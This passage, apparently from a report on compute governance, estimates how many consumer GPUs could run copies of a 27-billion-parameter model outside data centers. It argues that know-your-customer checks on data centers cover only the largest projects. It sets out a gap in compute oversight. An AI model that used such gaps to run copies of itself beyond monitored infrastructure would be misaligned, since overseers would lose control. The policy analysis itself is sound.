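The falling share helps KYC only with the largest projects, such as big training runs or running millions of copies of a leading model, which increasingly depend on data centers. The share fell because data centers grew, not because fewer consumer cards were in use. In the middle case, about 4.5 million cards with at least 24 GB were in use, probably more than ever before, and each could run its own copy of a 27-billion-parameter model. One percent of them could run 45,000 copies, using about 0.04% of the world's large-memory capacity.
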